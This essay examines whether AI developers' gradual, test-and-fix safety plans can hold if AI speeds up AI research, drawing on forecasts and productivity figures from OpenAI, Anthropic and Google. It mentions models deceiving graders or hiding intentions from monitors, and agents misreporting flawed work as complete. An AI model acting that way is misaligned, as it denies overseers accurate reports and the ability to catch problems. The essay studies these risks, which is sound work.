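# How AI developers' plans for gradual progress fit their forecasts that AI will speed up AI research

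## What does it mean for a safety plan to assume gradual progress?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three plan to make advanced AI safe in stages. They build a model somewhat stronger than the last, test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, fix what they find, and move on to the next. All three also expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, which would bring the next model sooner and leave less time for testing and fixing. Whether the plan can still work under those conditions depends on what "gradual" means, because progress that is gradual relative to the resources that go into it can still happen in a short time.

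### Between one model and the next

A developer that has just trained a large model does not yet know everything the model can do, so the work between two models starts with finding out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind goes about it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence. The paper covers systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

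Staff first run dangerous capability evaluations, sets of tasks that stand in for some real harm, such as the steps of a cyberattack. They set a warning score in advance. If the model scores below it, the developer argues that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the harm. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards: training the model further to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, giving access only to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. A red team then attacks the safeguards. The developer gives this team advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than the company's own testers can. Monitoring continues after release, and staff use what they learn from it in their work on the next model.

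The other half of the problem, besides misuse by people, is misalignment, where the model itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against it. The developer tries to train the model to have the right aims and, in case that has failed, treats it as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

An oversight cycle is the time a developer needs to evaluate a model, understand the results, build a safeguard and check that it works.

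The method is trial and error, and it works when the problems in each model help researchers prepare for the next. For example, if a model tries clumsily to deceive the people grading it, researchers can study how the deception comes about, build a detector, and try it on the next model, which deceives a little better. But if the first model to deceive anyone does it well, researchers will have had no real examples to study or to test their detectors on, and the model can fool the evaluation that should warn them. Shah and colleagues give an extreme case of the same problem. They think that if developers went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, some major unforeseen problem would very likely turn up.

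When the potential harm is severe, developers have to start work on safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capability that calls for them. Shah and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". But developers can only usefully prepare so far ahead, so Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and put off anything more powerful. Putting off more powerful capabilities is reasonable only if there is some warning before they arrive.

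### AI research done by AI

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, divides that work roughly between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get the computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with engineering, especially coding.

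Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on AI policy, says that the automation of AI research is unlikely to come as one recognisable event, and that in an important sense it has already begun. The early stages can look ordinary. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

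That anecdote is also a small example of the feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. Shah and colleagues describe a larger version, in which automated research makes AI systems more numerous and more efficient, so that they can do still more research and progress keeps accelerating. They call this plausible, based on economic growth models. The workshop's participants with strong views were divided. Some expected rapid progress to very advanced capabilities, while others expected slower progress that levels off much earlier, limited by whatever part of the research does not speed up.

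Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the stronger idea that AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. In full RSI, people contribute nothing. Definitions vary, so whether RSI has arrived depends on which one is used. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term only for full automation. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses it as soon as AI systems contribute to their own improvement. RSI is under way or close to it on the looser definition, but not on the stricter one, since Sarma and colleagues found that no system any company had disclosed by October 2026 set its own research agenda or designed its own successors.

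The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea before any of these companies existed, in a lecture at IBM printed in 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He argued that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued the slow work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people a chance to adapt. His better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence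 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Toner and colleagues name two ways the loop could make a developer's job harder. First, people would understand less of the research, because AI systems would do more of it and leave less that a person could read and check. Second, people would have less time to notice a new capability, understand it and respond. Less understanding makes the oversight cycle longer, and faster progress means that AI advances further during each cycle.

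### Three yardsticks for a step

A jump is a gain in capability far larger than expected from the earlier trend. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on which variable the trend is plotted against.

One way to measure progress is by the capability gained per unit of input, where inputs are computing power, data and research effort, whether from people or AI systems. By this measure, progress is smooth if each doubling of inputs adds about as much capability as the one before. Good expected much steeper progress. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

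Another choice is gain per month, which sets capability against calendar time, meaning ordinary elapsed time. Governments and the public live by this yardstick.

The last is gain per oversight cycle, which is how much more capable AI becomes while the developer is still evaluating, understanding and fixing its existing systems.

An invented series of seven models shows how much these can differ. A single test measures general capability in points, each model takes twice the inputs of the one before, and an oversight cycle always lasts six months. People do nearly all the research up to Model 4. Model 4 can do most of it, so research effort then grows with the number of copies the company can run, and inputs double much faster.

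| Model | Inputs (Model 1 = 1) | Score | Months since previous model | Gain per doubling of inputs | Gain per month | Gain per oversight cycle, at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 50 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 6 | 32 | 60 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 64 | 70 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

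The score forms a straight line from Model 1 to Model 7 when plotted against doublings of inputs, but the line bends sharply upward at Model 4 when plotted against calendar time. Anyone who extended the calendar trend from before Model 4 would have expected a score of 45 six months after that model, but the score is 70.

The change is more drastic for safety researchers than either plot suggests. In the early years, they finish their work on each model half a year before the next one arrives. But Model 4 takes them six months, and by the time they have a safeguard they trust, Model 7 is already running. Suppose Model 5 was the first to hide its intentions from a monitor. The fix is ready nine months after Model 4 arrives, and Model 7 has then been running for three months. Each model gave a fair preview of the next, but the researchers didn't have time to study it before the next one arrived.

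Gain per month and gain per oversight cycle move together in the table only because the cycle stays at six months. If AI tools cut the cycle to one month, the developer could complete each model's cycle by the time the next model arrived, even at the fastest pace shown. It could also wait to train Model 5 until Model 4's cycle was complete. Conversely, if models kept arriving once a year but became so hard to examine that a cycle took two years, the gain per cycle would rise from 5 points to 20 even though the gain per month stayed the same. The AI Security Institute has raised a broadly similar concern. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though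 it remained "highly uncertain".

The line in the invented series is also straight only because the research that Models 4, 5 and 6 do counts as an input. If only chips, data and human staff counted, the later models would look like jumps by that measure too. Outsiders cannot currently measure AI systems' research input at a real company. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the developers have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI systems' ideas.

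Outsiders also don't see every new model right away, because developers often use a model in their own research before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. If the invented company kept Models 5 and 6 to itself, the public would see Model 4 and then, six months later, a model 30 points better. Toner and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which research speeds up enormously inside a company and few outsiders notice until the resulting systems are suddenly in use outside it.

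Trial and error requires the gain per oversight cycle to stay small. A small gain per unit of input helps, because a developer that raises its inputs in small steps will then meet new capabilities in small steps and can stop to examine each one, but it does not guarantee time to do so. We therefore need to know which measure of progress each developer's plan requires to be gradual, and which measure the company expects to be gradual. Google DeepMind has put part of its answer in writing. The assumption that Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity" rules out large jumps in general capability when inputs rise gradually, but does not limit the pace of progress in calendar time.

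## When do the developers expect AI to automate AI research?

People at all three developers have said publicly that AI is taking over research work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given dates for some of the next steps. The dates are hard to compare because they refer to different kinds of system. Some forecasts are for a tool that carries out research tasks set by a person. Others are for an automated researcher that runs projects under supervision, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The most far-reaching are for a system that builds its successor alone, which is full RSI. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* reports a remark by an Anthropic co-founder, who imagined telling such a system to make a better version of itself, which it would then do.

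The difference matters for oversight because people who direct a tool can check each result before they set the next task. People who supervise an automated researcher receive a finished project, after the AI has already made many decisions. Under full RSI, they would have to examine a new model that no person had helped design.

### OpenAI's intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he believed the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026, according to a 2026 report in The Information. The company's next goal was an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal.

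OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed, how much help it may have, or how much of a human intern's job it must be able to do.

The company did publish some evidence on the first two points. It used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents (AI systems that carry out work in many steps) had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with no clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once, and the definition also includes longer tasks, of a few days. High-level planning was still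 a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since interns also get a lot of direction. But it means that a system that needs frequent correction could meet the goal.

Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, gave the few-days standard as the target six months before OpenAI graded itself, so OpenAI did not make it up when it did so. But he also called the intern "autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with a system that works under human direction. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, used a more everyday test, telling The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

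The 2028 goal is more ambitious but not full RSI. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as working under human supervision. Heaven reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has in mind "a whole research lab in a data center", made up of systems that can work indefinitely and coherently, as people do. OpenAI's September post gives no test for whether the company has built the automated researcher, and no date for full RSI.

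### Anthropic's trend line

Anthropic's most detailed forecast is in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, which Axios covered on 4 June 2026 in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. The forecast extends a trend in measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later another Claude model managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Favaro and Clark estimate that this task length has recently doubled roughly every four months. If the trend holds, they write, in 2026 models could start completing tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

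The trend in task length supports the developers' forecasts. If the length of task that AI systems can finish half the time keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 12 hours in March 2026 to 48 hours by November, slightly more than a working week, and to 96 hours by March 2027. But a system that can do this is still a tool if a person has to choose its tasks, so the trend alone isn't enough to predict when an automated researcher will arrive.

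The missing ability is "research taste", the judgement to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Favaro and Clark accept that Claude is still well behind people at this, but they offer one early sign that it is catching up. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

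Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's next move was poor. In a second set, where the next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that the models improved, but not that Claude could direct a research programme.

Favaro and Clark argue that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good taste, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They think AI development is likely heading towards substantial automation with people still setting the direction. Their timeline dates the next step, when AI builds itself, only as "20XX?".

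Clark has been more specific elsewhere. *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that he gave an AI system about a 30% chance of building its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. OpenAI wants a supervised AI researcher by March 2028, only nine months before the date by which Clark thinks AI will more likely than not be able to work unsupervised.

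In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026 calling for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry". This can only be true on the looser definition, in which AI contributes to its own improvement. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried a statement by another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who said METR had concluded from its investigation inside the company that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

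### Google's remarks

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was beginning to enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models working side by side on the next version. He was speaking in a video about the making of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, published on 14 October 2026, and he expected the team to have moved on to later models by the time the public saw it. Jawa Pos' *Sergey Brin Sebut AI Google Memasuki Fase Perbaikan Diri* (2026) gives his remarks in Indonesian, from a Business Insider report.

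Google DeepMind was more cautious in its own safety report on Argon. The company had found no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026).

Brin and the safety report can both be right, because a company can use AI throughout its research before the research as a whole gets much faster. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, took roughly this view when Kantrowitz asked him, in *Sundar Pichai*, about the risks of speeding towards RSI. He described a continuum on which AI agents already help researchers with many parts of model development, and said Google was "pretty far from the end state". On Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October, he said "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because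 of RSI" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), but did not say what would accelerate or by how much.

| Who and when | What they forecast | By when | Has it come due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI", roughly what others call AGI | Early 2027 | No |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A research intern: a tool under human direction | September 2026 | Yes; OpenAI declared it met on 6 September |
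| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | No |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | A successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI completes tasks that take a skilled person days | 2026 | At the end of the year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI completes tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | No |
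| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude's code is better than its engineers' own | "Within the year" | At the latest in June 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | RSI is starting across the industry | Already | A claim about the present, with no test attached |
| Sergey Brin, October 2026 | Google is entering a cycle of self-improvement | Already | A claim about the present, with no test attached |
| Sundar Pichai, October 2026 | Continued acceleration because of RSI | October 2027 | No |

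In interviews, employees have given earlier dates than their companies have. In October 2026 the firm Gladstone AI published a report based partly on interviews with specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The specialists expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to begin in earnest within three to twelve months, according to iXBT.

### What outsiders expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, separately from that of a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, every forecaster in the group expected the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Their estimates of the chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35%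 to 65%. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these forecasts, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people had started to treat 2027 as the baseline.

These dates are earlier than OpenAI's. A superhuman researcher in 2027 would arrive before the automated researcher OpenAI has scheduled and, by the group's definition, would be more capable. METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before influenced the update more than any other single factor.

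Paul Christiano's forecast has a similar date but a wider scope. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped make chatbots usable, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) makes clear that he speaks only for himself. In a November podcast, he saw "a reasonable chance" that developers would produce AI systems much better than humans at almost everything within a year. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarised his view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports both statements.

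BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had seen. He said machine learning is a lot like mathematics and could see a similar surge. He conceded that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, but thought the extra money and attention going into automated AI research partly made up for these differences. The analogy is suggestive at best, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas an idea for training a model may need a large and expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

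On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper on the pace of AI with Pachocki and Clark as co-authors. According to Exame's article that month, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they noted that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Anthropic's trend line gives a similar result. A task length of 12 hours in March 2026, doubling every four months, would reach 768 hours by March 2028, or about 19 working weeks. Forecasts that extend the same trend will agree whether or not the trend continues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

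The Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which covers far more than AI research.

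That explains why the panel's dates are later than OpenAI's, but not why they are about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's. The project sees a substantial chance that a system able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, and such a system would come close to meeting the institute's definition. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's findings and the autumn's results in mathematics. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

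### Who gains from an early date

OpenAI chose and defined the intern goal, then judged that it had met the goal, using data that only OpenAI holds. The same is true of most forecasts in the table. If the developer's staff decide what counts as a research task, a success or an intervention, an outsider who disagrees with the definition can't redo the count.

The companies also have a financial interest in these forecasts. Fortune (2026) noted that when Anthropic published its June forecast, investors valued the company at almost $1 trillion and it was preparing to go public. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. It also quotes the analyst Michael Spencer, who observed that the latest huge seed funding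 rounds had gone to start-ups working on automating AI research.

Pichai was speaking to shareholders in a quarter when Alphabet had spent $51.4 billion on capital investment and its free cash flow had fallen to minus $9.1 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That spending is easier to justify if AI is about to speed up its own development. Google was also trying to show that it had caught up with its rivals. By August it had delayed its flagship model by two months because the model still trailed them in areas such as coding, sources told Reuters in The Indian Express' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*.

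Developers also have an incentive not to make these forecasts, because a company that says its product may soon build its own successors invites regulation. In September 2026, Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Anthropic used its June forecast to argue that the world should have the option of pausing. A company that only wanted to raise money would be safer advertising its engineers' productivity and not mentioning loss of control.

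METR was given access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and it also concluded that progress had sped up. This is better evidence against mere salesmanship. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the work harder for others to check. Because the report changed so many outside forecasts, those forecasts now depend partly on Anthropic's data too.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

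OpenAI's goal of building an AI intern is the only one of the developers' dated goals that has clearly come due, and whether OpenAI met it depends on a loose definition. Anthropic's forecast that AI will handle tasks lasting days in 2026 is hard to check for a different reason, which is that METR's current tasks are too short. By June, METR had found that one Claude model could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. That is two working days, which arguably counts as "days", but METR would need longer tasks to tell two days from five.

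Outside forecasters have changed their minds in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group now expected a smaller research speed-up before that point. Within months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that then occurred.

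Others were surprised in the same direction. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by at most 1.3 times. METR's central estimate of the overall acceleration at Anthropic was about two times, most of it probably due to AI, though the low end of its range was 1.3. So the sceptics have recently been wrong about the speed-up, but only for research that people still directed. Nobody has yet tested a forecast about what happens once people stop directing it.

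The next large claim to reach its deadline is Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, gave it about a 6% chance. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said that a more precise one, with intermediate predictions, would have been better. Because the forecast was imprecise, the paper had to define powerful AI precisely enough for anyone to tell whether the prediction had come true.

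## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Forecasts of how fast AI will speed up AI research depend partly on how much it already does. Estimates of the speedup in autumn 2026 range from 1.1 to 12 times, mainly because they measure different things. Lines of code and hours of agent time measure how busy researchers and their tools are, and surveys measure how productive researchers feel. Finding out whether progress itself has sped up requires comparing how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved before, and then working out how much of the change is due to AI.

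### Lines of code and hours of agent time

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company launched its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This daily output had stayed flat for the company's first four years and began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it.

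The company says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures only the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would probably never have put someone on the job for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

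In July 2026 Thomas Kwa tried to turn the eightfold figure into an estimate of how much more research each person gets done. In the model that METR (2026) published, U is that overall gain and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. The share of research work that consisted of coding before AI is β, and σ is how easily extra code can substitute for other research work:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

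Kwa could not observe g directly, but he could observe the rise in code output, M = 8. M and g can differ because people change how much time they spend on coding when coding gets faster. The model relates the two by M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

When σ is 1, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so M equals g and the gain is U = 8^β. If coding was 40% of the work, U is about 2.3. U barely depends on σ. With the same 40%, it is 2.2 when σ is 0.5 and 2.3 when σ is 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work (a low σ), each extra line helps less, but engineers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding far more than eight times faster. These two effects roughly cancel.

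Kwa concluded that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, though others at METR disagreed. One weakness is that the calculation counts a new line of code as worth as much as an old one. If half the code engineers now merge were worthless, M would be 4, and the gain at 40% would be 1.7.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each for every day of human work. The Russian site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's November figures showed 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. The median researcher's daily use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports an even larger increase, with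 agent output for the typical research employee rising 124-fold since December.

OpenAI does not claim that its research became 124 times faster. An agent can work all night on a task and fail, and on longer tasks it often succeeds only after a person steps in. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

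### Tests of research skill

Task tests at least show whether the agents' work succeeds. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, the model has to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

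Because the exercise stays the same, it allows a fair comparison between models. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Also, someone else sets the goal, and the model decides only how to reach it.

Anthropic's test of research taste comes closer to measuring judgement. The best model's suggestions beat poor human moves 64% of the time, but models beat strong human moves about 20% of the time. If those rates held for every decision, the model would win more than half the time overall only if more than two-thirds of researchers' moves were poor.

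OpenAI has measured how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. According to its November update, between March and October 2026 the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often report a task as complete when their work contains mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

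Researchers choose what to delegate, so the rise may not come from better models alone. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned which jobs agents handle well, and understate it if they have started to hand over harder jobs of the same length.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate of 76% on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The two companies' tasks and standards differ too much to show whose agents are better.

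In two experiments, researchers gave AI agents a whole research project. In the first, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

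The other experiment had a worse outcome. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

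Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please about a question from their own paper. Still, the contrast between the experiments fits the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's agents had a score they could keep improving, whereas the agents in the second experiment had to produce an answer that an expert would accept.

### What the researchers think

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

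Outside researchers were less convinced. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it. It also called for Anthropic and its senior researchers to commit to estimates of their own. METR had similar complaints about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR's May 2026 review concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

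People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's February 2026 progress report describes trials in which models from early 2025 slowed software developers down, while later models sped them up. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents said that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier findings.

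By October, employees answering informal polls on Anthropic's Slack estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

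OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff a more demanding question, about what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power in a separate question. Someone who would accept the first trade thinks that 60 people with the agents can do at least as much as 100 without them, which makes each person with the agents worth about 1.7 without them. This figure is a rough conversion of a hypothetical choice, but it is far below 4 or 12.

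Staff at OpenAI also said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people. Those working on safety and on post-training (the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour) credited people with all the main ideas. Some researchers on pre-training, the first and largest stage, had worked out solutions with OpenAI's agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

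Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure AI's share of the company's research by counting rather than relying on opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year.

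The index measures Claude's share of the work, though, and that share can rise without research getting any faster. If Claude does a lot of useful but minor work that nobody did before, its share grows even when the projects that determine the next model take as long as ever.

### More output, less progress

Suppose a researcher has ideas for ten experiments but only has time for two, so she runs the two that look most promising. If AI gives her time for all ten, she runs five times as many experiments, but her progress rises by less than that because she expected less from the other eight. Some of those eight may also have to wait for computing power, and people at Anthropic already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

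Even if AI speeds up research, models would not improve faster by the same factor, because part of the improvement from one model to the next comes from training with more computing power. Suppose half of each year's progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If AI doubles the rate at which researchers find better methods, while computing power grows as before, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. Researchers would have to find better methods three times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast.

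Staff can therefore be right that they get several times as much done even if their company's models improve only a little faster. Investigators have to measure the models' improvement directly to find out how much it has sped up.

### METR inside Anthropic

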